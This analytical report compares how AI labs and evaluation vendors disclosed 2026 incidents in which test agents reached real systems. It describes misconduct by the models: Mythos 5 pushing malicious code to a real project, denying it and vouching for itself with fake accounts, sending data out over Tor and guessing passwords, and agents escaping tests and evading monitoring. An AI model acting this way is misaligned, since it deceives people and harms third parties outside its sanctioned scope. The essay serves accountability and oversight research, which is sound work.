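On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the agents had been acting on real people and organisations since 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

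A student had probably noticed the problem before AISI did. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identified him as Sinan Can Demir of the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 summer internships and had turned to GitHub to build a portfolio, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). There he came across the code that AISI's agent was trying to slip into a public project, and he warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied it, replaced the malicious code with a new version and used a second fake account to vouch for itself. The agent must still have been running at that point, and AISI shut everything down within an hour of the alarm, so Demir's warning very likely came before anyone at the institute knew.

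AISI said it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures". It did trace the behaviour to its own test that way, and elsewhere in the post it acknowledged that a member of the public had examined the code. It did not name him or the project, which protected people who had never agreed to take part.

AISI's count was unusually complete. The institute ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of them it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that the overwhelming majority of the runs had gone as intended, and on its figures 92% did. It also published how many runs each of the two models had, so their rates can be compared. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

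Like Irregular, AISI argued that its cases weren't separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had reported the number of actions and runs, so readers could judge this argument for themselves.

AISI's summary described the harm a little more favourably than the accompanying technical report did. It said that the most serious attempts had failed and that AISI had found no resulting real-world harm. It mentioned "limited real-world effect" in some cases but left the details to the technical report. A diagram from that report, described by Willison (2026), shows that when a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code, the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment he was using. His caution prevented anything worse. AISI conceded in general terms that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

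AISI reported several specific mistakes. In a number of runs, misconfigured prompts had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. The institute had left internet access open because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it hadn't revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It also disclosed that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which means it had left them out of the tests in which agents were instructed to attack.

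Some of the post reads more like advocacy. AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said that it existed to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. It also described the exercise as a controlled evaluation, which is an overstatement because the test reached strangers' inboxes. An institute whose job is to warn about dangerous models can present its own accident as a discovery more easily than a vendor selling safe testing can. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new models. AISI's report is poor evidence for that theory, because an institute staging a demonstration would be unlikely to volunteer that its prompts were broken.

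Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents, and thought what followed was entirely predictable. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice and the disclosure the right decision, but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

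AISI was slower to tell OpenAI, which said it heard on 3 August, six days after the alarm and one day before publication. Staff may simply have reached GPT-5.6 Sol's actions later in their review, since those were confined to one run and the Tor traffic that set off the alarm came from Mythos 5. AISI's post doesn't say when it identified GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. OpenAI made no complaint, and its statement added some details, including that the prompt had named several systems as off limits and that its model had picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

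After publishing its report, AISI turned down interview requests from Scientific American and referred Reuters to the report. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI didn't name the other five models. It had by then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, was continuing a wider audit, and planned an outside review by METR. Anthropic, whose model caused most of the trouble, left the case out of its September assessment but said it intended to examine those transcripts too.

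### METR's time-horizon correction

METR is best known for its time-horizon estimates, so a mistake in calculating them matters as much to its readers as a break-in. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation mistakenly included a penalty that flattened METR's curves.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when t equals h. The correct fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it was largest for steep curves.

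As a simplified example, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve through that point falls to 50% at nine hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the curve falls to 50% at about eleven and a half hours, although the model has not performed any better. For a weak model that completes 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from just under seven minutes to just over five.

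METR reported in a later note on the mistake that the penalty had tended to lower its estimates for weak models and raise those for strong ones. Since the strong models are mostly the recent ones, the error would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. Correcting it therefore made METR's headline finding less striking.

In the note, which used results up to 20 March, METR called the error a mistake and looked for others. Some of the findings were awkward for METR. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but this fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 35%. In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, but its estimated horizon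 fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been changing the shape of the curve.

Few customers would like to read that about a number they had paid a vendor for. But METR also had fairly little to lose by admitting it. The correction lowered recent estimates by at most 20%, while METR's published margins of error were often a factor of two in either direction, so hardly any conclusion that allowed for those margins had to change.

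### METR's stolen key and exposed database

The security failures were more embarrassing, and METR took longer to make them public. In March a researcher set up some AI agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet but meant to be protected by a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application (an AI had written most of it), and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login. An intruder found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets a program use a company's models) and got it. Over three weeks the intruder used up credits worth about $600,000, according to the account METR (2026) published on 31 August.

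METR was frank about why it hadn't noticed the theft. Its staff were used to enormous usage and streams of odd error messages. The dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding its limits. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, there was no bill to alert it and no spending limit to hit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* pointed out that the sum is the commercial value of the credits, not money METR lost. Once METR recognised the theft, it alerted the developer, which it didn't name.

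In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to unreleased models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally let one of its databases be queried through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only material on public models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR also disclosed in a footnote that it had taken the vulnerable service down when it first heard of the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug.

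METR described both incidents as near-misses. That is a fair description of the database incident, but it understates the one involving the key, because the intruder got three weeks of computing at someone else's expense. In the post, METR doesn't give the date it discovered the theft, or say how long the database was open or how much sensitive material it contained.

METR published the post about five months after the theft. It wrote that its description of its safeguards was accurate as of 30 July, so it may have had a draft ready a month before publication. It had shown the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made "some minor wording changes" in response, but didn't specify them. Some of the data related to those companies' models, so they had a reasonable claim to see the post in advance, and METR disclosed that they had. Even so, METR, a non-profit that takes no money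 from developers, had let them comment on how it described its own failures.

The public might never have heard of either incident if METR had not disclosed it. The others who knew were the intruders, METR's security consultants, the researcher who collected the bounty and at least one developer, and none of them had published an account. METR's post is therefore stronger evidence of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's announcement in July, though it came at the end of a summer in which many others in the industry had admitted failures.

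METR also checked whether agents in its own tests had attacked outsiders, as AISI's had. An initial scan found no evidence that any had hacked third parties, and METR promised a more detailed update soon. It did not say how many transcripts the scan covered, and a first scan can miss things, as Anthropic's did.

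## Comparing the disclosures and testing the commercial explanation

Irregular published less about its failure than Anthropic or AISI did about theirs. Fear of losing customers could explain this, but so could legal advice, contracts or lack of time. To choose between these explanations, one has to compare the accounts on the same points, because an omission that all three organizations made is weak evidence about vendors in particular.

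### What each account contained

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a well-established model for such a comparison. Since 2018 it has required organisations to report breaches of personal data to a regulator, within 72 hours where feasible. They must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affected, the likely consequences, and what they have done or plan to do about it. They must also warn the people affected if the risk to them is high, and a supplier that handles data for a client must tell the client of a breach without undue delay. Most of the criteria in the table come from these duties. Asking for dated remedies is slightly stricter than the law, but outsiders need a date to check whether a promised fix has happened.

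Two criteria are specific to AI. The first is naming the models, which lets readers match reports by different companies. The second is outside review, which matters because an organisation that investigates itself also decides where to look. METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents by August and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

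The GDPR covers reports to regulators about personal data, so a gap in a blog post doesn't mean anyone broke the law. Two non-binding American schemes deal more directly with AI. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a playbook from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for sharing details of AI security threats. More than 120 organisations have since proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*. Its members would disclose unauthorised access, data breaches and cases where an agent kept probing a target after suspicion arose. The last category seems to fit the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, a fact that Irregular left out.

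The table covers only the first public accounts, not later corrections. Its entries come from posts by AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and METR, except those for Google, which come from press coverage, mainly Constantin's. The OpenAI column covers the test Irregular built, and the METR column covers METR's stolen key and exposed database.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Irregular | Google | METR |
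|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from learning to publishing | 7 | 7 | 6 | 18 | About 50 | Over 130 (stolen key) |
| Total count | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 3 incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs | No | No, only a rate | 3 systems | 2 incidents |
| Dates of the failure | 25–28 July | From April | No | No | May | March and May |
| Models named | Both involved | Two of three | No | No | Gemini, version unclear | Not relevant |
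| Third parties told | GitHub, its users and others | Two of three reached | Yes, no details | Yes, no details | Unclear | The developer |
| Cause stated | Yes, several | In part | In part | In part | Irregular's shared fault | Yes, in detail |
| Dated remedies | Tests stopped 28 July, rest undated | Tests stopped 23 July, rest mostly undated | No | No | Unclear | In place by 30 July |
| Outside review | METR, planned | METR, in talks | None mentioned | None mentioned | Unclear | Its own consultant |

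OpenAI does not sell evaluations, yet its account of the failure has the same gaps as Irregular's. OpenAI depended on Irregular for some of the facts, but it presumably knew which of its own models Irregular had been testing. In the same post, it named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model in AISI's test and gave the number of actions.

### How long each organisation took

Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July and published seven days later, on 30 July. AISI's alarm went off on 28 July, and AISI published its post on 4 August, also seven days later. OpenAI published on 4 August too, six days after Irregular notified it on 29 July.

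Irregular published on 14 August, 18 days after it heard from Anthropic on 27 July. Google learned of its case in late July, and the public learned of it on 18 September. If Irregular told Google and Meta between 27 and 31 July, the delay was 49 to 53 days for Google and five to nine days for Meta, which gave the press only a short statement.

METR's delay is harder to calculate because METR did not say when it discovered that its key had been stolen. The theft happened in March, and the intruder used the key for three weeks. If METR discovered the theft when the use stopped, it did so between about 22 March and 21 April, 132 to 162 days before it published on 31 August.

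These figures depend heavily on the date from which the days are counted. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August and published it on 9 September, so that disclosure took between nine and 39 days. Irregular's 18 days fall within that range, and its speed was not unusual.

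Irregular said it had let the relevant customers speak first, but that explains only part of the delay. Meta was the last of the three customers to speak that summer, on 5 August, nine days after Irregular had heard from Anthropic. Irregular then took another nine days to publish its own account. It may just have needed that time to investigate and write, which would be ordinary.

### Other reasons for a thin account

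Concern for the victims would explain why nobody named the companies whose systems the models had entered. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding most of its transcripts. But leaving out a count or a model's name does little to protect a victim. Irregular didn't name the site, but it did say that the site lacked common security practices and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. That was an odd thing to volunteer if Irregular was mainly concerned about the site's owner.

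A small staff would tend to make an evaluator's account of its failures late and rough. METR's post was very late, and its response to the incidents included hiring a security lead, but the post explained METR's mistakes at length. Irregular may well have lacked the time for a full technical report, but it would have needed only a sentence to say that Anthropic had found the open connection first, or that the connection had gone unnoticed since at least April.

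If the disclosures had gaps because investigations were unfinished, later accounts should fill them. Later accounts did so for OpenAI in late August, Anthropic in September and AISI in October. Irregular's co-founder said in September that its analysis was finished, but no fuller account from the company was known by early December. The unfinished investigation was a reasonable excuse for leaving out a total in August, but it became weaker each month.

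Irregular's duties to its clients explain more. On 14 August the public knew of three affected customers, so a total of four would have revealed that another developer was keeping quiet, and reporters would soon have worked out that it was Google. Irregular also wrote that companies should share evidence such as model transcripts only under a framework set up in advance, which suggests it had no such arrangement with its customers. But after Google's announcement, a complete count would no longer have exposed Google, and Irregular still gave no total number of incidents. Confidentiality also could not have stopped it from repeating the dates and model names that Anthropic had already published.

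Fear of lawsuits could explain another omission, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all failed to say who had opened the internet connection and how. Any of them might face claims from the victims or from one another, so a lawyer would probably have advised each of them to say little about it. A cautious lawyer might also have deleted Irregular's admission of "human oversight" in choosing the company name, but Anthropic had already reported that its partner chose the name.

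A company worried mainly about blame would probably also blame someone else. The outside experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the people who had built the test environments. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, spoke of "preventable security mistakes". Irregular could have responded by blaming Anthropic's loosely worded prompt or the model's conduct, but it did neither. AISI, which has no customers to please, did stress how new and deceptive the models' behaviour was.

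This contrast is the best evidence that Irregular's business relationships shaped its account. A vendor protecting its sales would avoid embarrassing its customers and assure them that their own systems were safe, and Irregular did both. But Anthropic was also polite about Irregular, despite having nothing to sell it. Some of the courtesy probably came from having to investigate a shared problem together. Being lenient about a customer's model is also different from hiding one's own mistakes.

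Commercial and legal caution would both discourage Irregular from saying who had discovered the fault, how long it had lasted and how many scenarios it had affected. The public record isn't enough to distinguish the two. If the notices Irregular sent its customers in late July included these facts, the company knew them and chose not to publish them. Even then, proving a commercial motive would take evidence of why it made that choice, such as internal discussion of how buyers would react.

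### How much so few cases can show

Google and METR don't fit a simple division between vendors and everyone else. Google doesn't depend on evaluation contracts, yet it took almost three times as long as Irregular to disclose. METR, a non-profit, took longer still, though it then published much more. OpenAI disclosed quickly but said little about Irregular's test. Speed and detail evidently don't go together, and neither depends in any simple way on how an organisation earns its money.

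Some organisations also had less to lose than Irregular by being open. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so it could publish an exact count without admitting that it had damaged anyone's systems. METR believed that the intruders had seen no sensitive information, and its consultant, the security firm Calif, had checked METR's findings on the stolen key. Anthropic reported real damage, but the faulty environment belonged to a partner. Irregular had built the environment from which models broke into strangers' systems, and its business depends on such environments.

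OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the closest match, because OpenAI ran the test and another company was harmed. OpenAI eventually published far more than Irregular has, but by then Hugging Face had given its own account and state attorneys general were demanding answers. Irregular's victims have stayed anonymous, and no comparable pressure on the company is publicly known.

The small number of cases would be a problem even if the comparison were fair. Suppose Irregular's account were clearly the thinnest of the six in the table. If selling evaluations made no difference, Irregular would still have a one in six chance of coming last, so the result could easily be chance. No published account from Trajectory Labs, the other vendor, has come to light. Ranking it last and Irregular second to last out of seven gives a stronger pattern. There are 21 ways to choose two organisations from seven,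 so the probability of the two vendors filling the bottom two places by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

But that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. It treats the cases as independent, even though four of the accounts concern the same fault at Irregular. It also assumes that Irregular ranks clearly below OpenAI, which it doesn't. And Trajectory Labs may have had good reasons for its silence.

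These cases are few, but they are enough to rule out the claim that only vendors delay disclosures or leave things out of them. They also show that a vendor's summary can give readers a more favourable picture than its customers' accounts. They can't show how often this happens, or how much of it would disappear if someone other than the developer paid the vendor.

### How complete the developers' own accounts were

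The developers' disclosures would be a poor standard for judging Irregular if they also left out a lot. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments, hijacking websites or trying to avoid monitoring.

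That number is far higher than Anthropic's four incidents or AISI's 19 actions, but it covers a much broader range of events. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said the total included failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the cases were not known to have caused real-world harm.

Large totals are also easy to reach. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 700,000 such runs would produce 10,500 escape attempts. Mills reported that developers conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so the companies could accumulate tens of thousands of problematic episodes even if they hid no serious break-ins.

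However, they had not yet told the public about every serious incident. In the days before the article, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including American government ones. OpenAI's long August report was therefore not a full account of its agents' misconduct. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the company had already expanded its list of affected services once, in late July. Sam Altman conceded in September that OpenAI's review had been slower than he wanted, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

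Anthropic's total depends on where it set the severity threshold. According to its September assessment, a wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look by Claude and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". That finding would still hold if there were thousands of milder cases. Irregular's failure to give a total is therefore a smaller departure from industry practice than it appears in the table, because nobody published a count of everything that went wrong. But Anthropic and AISI did count their worst cases, and Irregular could have counted the break-ins it knew about once its customers had all spoken publicly.

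### Independent reviews by METR

Outside investigators could settle some of these questions. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and planned to review AISI's. Neither review had appeared by early December, so there is no independent confirmation of the first accounts. The lack of a report on Anthropic's incidents is no sign that something went wrong. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September with an initial term of eight weeks, which would have run until at least 4 November, and the two sides could extend it.

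METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from competitors. If METR publishes its incident review on similar terms, readers may again have to take much of the evidence on trust.

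METR has published one incident review, which concerns OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, supported OpenAI's revised explanation of the agents' motive. This is a modest argument for outside review, though OpenAI had reached that explanation by the time the review appeared.

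The best check so far on AISI's test comes from AISI and Anthropic, which both have a stake in the result. On 23 October, each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compared the two. Both analyses supported the outline of AISI's August report and gave more detail on the faulty instructions, which had forbidden the use of a network that the model needed. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route.

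One new detail seems to conflict with the August report, in which AISI wrote that no agents had tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. Anthropic examined eight other runs and found that in six, Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. AISI may have meant only its wider network, and the computer may have been a disposable machine inside the test. An independent reviewer should still ask about it, because AISI had used the absence of such attacks to reassure readers.

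Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models behaved better but raised different explanations. In Anthropic's earlier recreation of the package attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training might be responsible. AISI said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic sells these models, and its explanation reflects better on them, but the company had also warned in September that results from a simulation might not carry over to the real world.

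METR's review of the Anthropic incidents should also cover the one from January, the earliest known case in Irregular's environments. Anthropic has only preliminarily assessed that case so far. METR has access to Anthropic's staff and earlier transcripts, so it may be able to establish how long the connection had been open and which company should have noticed.

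## Who evaluates frontier models, who pays, and what failure has cost

A vendor has a commercial reason to play down a failure only if admitting it would lose the vendor money. That depends largely on how many customers the vendor has and how easily they could switch vendors.

### How much of the testing outsiders do

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 75 public system cards for frontier models. It matched every evaluation the cards cited to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had funding from the developers whose models they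 helped to evaluate.

The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appeared repeatedly among the outside evaluators' funders. Some repetition would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, so the study compared the actual funding pattern with random allocation. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

It isn't surprising, though, that evaluators share funders more often than they would by chance. Foundations that specialise in AI safety don't pick grantees at random, and a few of them have far more money than the rest. Almost any small research field would probably show the same pattern. The comparison shows that many evaluators have the same funders, but not whether those funders influence what the evaluators publish.

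Counting evaluations also gives a short quiz the same weight as weeks of attempted hacking. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Philanthropies often publish their grants, while companies seldom publish what they pay suppliers, so commercial money is probably more common than the map suggests. Some evaluations are also hard to classify as internal or external. If a developer's staff run a test in an environment a vendor built, the developer could reasonably describe it as either in the system card.

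### Few sellers and few buyers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies. Many of them concentrate on particular risks. SecureBio, for instance, works on biological threats, so a developer unhappy with Irregular's hacking tests couldn't just send that work to SecureBio.

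A supplier's mistakes can affect every developer that uses it. In 2026, models from four developers broke out of tests from the same supplier, Irregular.

There are also few buyers, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and no general rule requires them to hire outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them, and describes the practice as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. If Irregular's four known frontier customers paid it equal amounts and it had no other income, losing one would cost it a quarter of its revenue. The real shares aren't public, and Irregular also works with governments.

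These two kinds of concentration affect a vendor's candour in opposite ways. A vendor with few buyers is hurt more by losing one, so it has a reason to keep quiet about anything that might drive one away. But customers who have few other vendors to choose from are less likely to leave, which makes admitting a failure safer than it would be in a crowded market.

Having few buyers also makes a public statement less valuable to a vendor. A company with thousands of customers has to reassure them in public, but Irregular has few enough frontier customers to call each one. It could tell them everything, keep their trust, and still have little commercial reason to tell anyone else. People with no contract, such as the owners of the systems its tests damaged, would lose out.

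### How evaluators earn their money

Irregular is the most clearly commercial of the evaluators that *Frontier AI Auditing* named. When it raised $80 million in September 2025, Irregular (2025) said it had reached "millions in annual revenue". The round was therefore probably worth several years of sales at that rate, so Irregular had to convince investors about its future as well as please its customers. A year later it had 50 employees.

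Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company was also improving the models' defensive abilities and helping with their training to make them safer. A vendor that helps to train a model and then evaluates it is partly evaluating its own work. Nothing suggests that this affected the summer's tests, but it gives Irregular another reason to want its customers' models to look good.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In January 2026 it left the non-profit that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Trajectory Labs. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate arm to sell software. Philanthropy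 still pays for some of its governance work and research.

Apollo tried to protect its purpose through its board. It reserved one of the three seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. Mission directors would still hold only a third of the seats, so the other directors could presumably overrule them on an ordinary vote.

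Apollo Research's Watcher software monitors coding agents for misbehaviour. Apollo said in a recruitment notice that many organisations were already using it. These customers make Apollo less dependent on the few companies that build frontier models, which ought to make it easier for Apollo to criticise one of them.

But the product creates its own conflict of interest, because Apollo also looks for weaknesses in developers' monitoring systems, which do a similar job, by attacking them. It did this for Anthropic and then, in September 2026, for OpenAI's Codex auto-review, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. The flaws it found were apparently real, since Apollo says it is working with OpenAI to reduce them. Still, Apollo gains when people worry about misbehaving agents, because it sells protection against them. This gives it a reason to play up other companies' failures,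 though not to be more forthcoming about its own.

Apollo Research's views on access also match its interests. In late September it argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo is right about the timing, but such access would also give evaluators like Apollo long-term work inside their most important customers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats the growing talk of "embedded" assessors as an early sign that the industry is capturing its evaluators. Both positions could be right, because an evaluator who sees more may also become more reluctant to fall out with its host.

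METR avoids much of this by taking no money from AI companies, but it relies on their free credits. It uses so many that the thief's $600,000 worth didn't stand out. If a developer withdrew its credits, METR would have to raise a large sum from donors or test less.

Epoch AI, the research group whose website Trajectory Labs' agents probed, relies mainly on donors too. Its *Funders* page lists three grants in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, totaling about $26.1 million, including $22.7 million in October. A non-profit can evidently depend on one donor as heavily as a vendor depends on one customer, but Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the models Epoch studies, so it has no obvious product to protect. Epoch also publishes the date and exact amount of its larger donations, while the best public figure for Irregular's income is "millions".

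### Irregular's valuation after the incidents

Investors were apparently willing to value Irregular far more highly after the incidents became known than before. Its 2025 round valued the company at $450 million, according to a source close to the deal cited in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025). On 23 September 2026, five days after Google became the fourth customer to report a breach, *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company was seeking money at more than three times its 2025 valuation.

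The round wasn't final, and Irregular didn't respond to the newspaper's questions. As of early December, there was no known announcement that it had closed. Investors may have agreed to the outline of the deal before the worst publicity. But talks were still continuing after all four developers' cases had become public, so the incidents had not driven away every investor.

Globes concluded that the reports had not harmed Irregular and had even created a buzz around it. Much of its evidence comes from Nevo's assurances about client relationships and his remark that more people were applying for jobs. He also said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". These may not have been new relationships, because SecurityWeek, reporting on the company's 2025 funding round, had already relayed Irregular's claim to be working side by side with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Looser collaborations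 may since have become paid contracts.

No developer is known to have dropped Irregular, but a customer could give its next contract to someone else, or build its own test environment, without announcing it.

By then, Irregular had also become more direct about the cause. Globes reported that it accepted some of the responsibility, attributing the breach to a wrong internet setting on its own side and to a particular setup in its customers' software. Its August post had been vaguer about both. If Globes paraphrased the company correctly, Irregular was trying to raise money when it admitted a specific mistake and said its customers had contributed. No customer or investor is known to have withdrawn as a result. The admission may have done little harm because the customers had already told the public about the fault, but it is still some evidence that Irregular could have been this specific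 in August without ruining itself.

### Investors who own shares in both sides

Irregular's backers also own parts of the companies it tests. Thrive Capital, one of the two firms leading the new round, is among OpenAI's top investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reported that OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, an investment vehicle that Thrive Capital had set up. Greenoaks, the other lead investor, and Sequoia, which co-led Irregular's 2025 round, were two of the four firms that led a $65 billion investment in Anthropic in May 2026. Sequoia and Thrive also took part in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026.

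None of these firms has said publicly how much of each developer it owns, but even a small holding would be worth far more than a stake in Irregular. Anthropic (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI (2026) reported $852 billion. One percent of Anthropic would therefore be worth $9.65 billion, more than six times Irregular's entire proposed value. If a frank account from Irregular would embarrass a developer, an investor who owns shares in both has a financial reason to prefer silence. The same investor also has a reason to want thorough testing, because a disaster caused by a badly tested model would cost far more than the embarrassment. There is no public sign that any investor tried to influence what Irregular said.

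These ties also affect how to interpret the $1.5 billion. Thrive and Greenoaks are well placed to ask OpenAI and Anthropic what they think of Irregular, so the investors' interest suggests that these customers hadn't given up on it. That interest is less useful as an independent judgement of Irregular's competence.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal. Recusal, or stepping aside because of a conflict of interest, works for an evaluator with a tie to one developer. It would be hard to apply to a vendor whose investors own shares in several of its main customers, because the vendor would have to turn away most of its business.

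### Arena and Scale AI

Arena, known as LMArena until early 2026, runs a popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) argued that the ranking favoured large developers, which could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

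Selecting the highest-scoring of many versions can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions are equally good and luck shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena disputed parts of the paper and denied treating developers unfairly.

The criticism did no visible commercial damage. The next month, Arena raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million. It then began selling evaluations to developers, and in January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. One likely reason is that the practice hadn't hurt its future customers. Large developers benefited from private testing, while the readers who might have been misled used the ranking for free. Arena's case also doesn't show how a vendor would fare commercially after reporting its own failure, since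 outsiders made the accusation and the company contested it.

Developers can leave a supplier quickly when their own interests are at stake, as happened with Scale AI. Scale mainly sold human-labelled data for training models, but it also did some evaluation work. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI was leaving too, though it said it had started winding down the work before the deal. In July Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

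Google worried that a rival would learn what it was working on. That worry didn't depend on any accusation that Scale had done bad work or hidden a mistake. Later that June, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept confidential client material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. This was a real security failure, but customers had already been reported to be leaving, so it can't explain their departures.

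Scale is only loosely comparable to Irregular, because it was much bigger and had many competitors eager to take over its contracts. Still, its case suggests that a testing vendor has most reason to fear leaking a client's secrets. If such a leak would drive the client away but breaking into a stranger's website would not, Irregular had a good commercial reason in August to emphasize the safety of its customers' own systems and data.

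### Why a boom hides the cost of failure

Irregular's rising valuation doesn't prove that the incidents cost it nothing, because during a boom the company might have been worth a great deal more without them.

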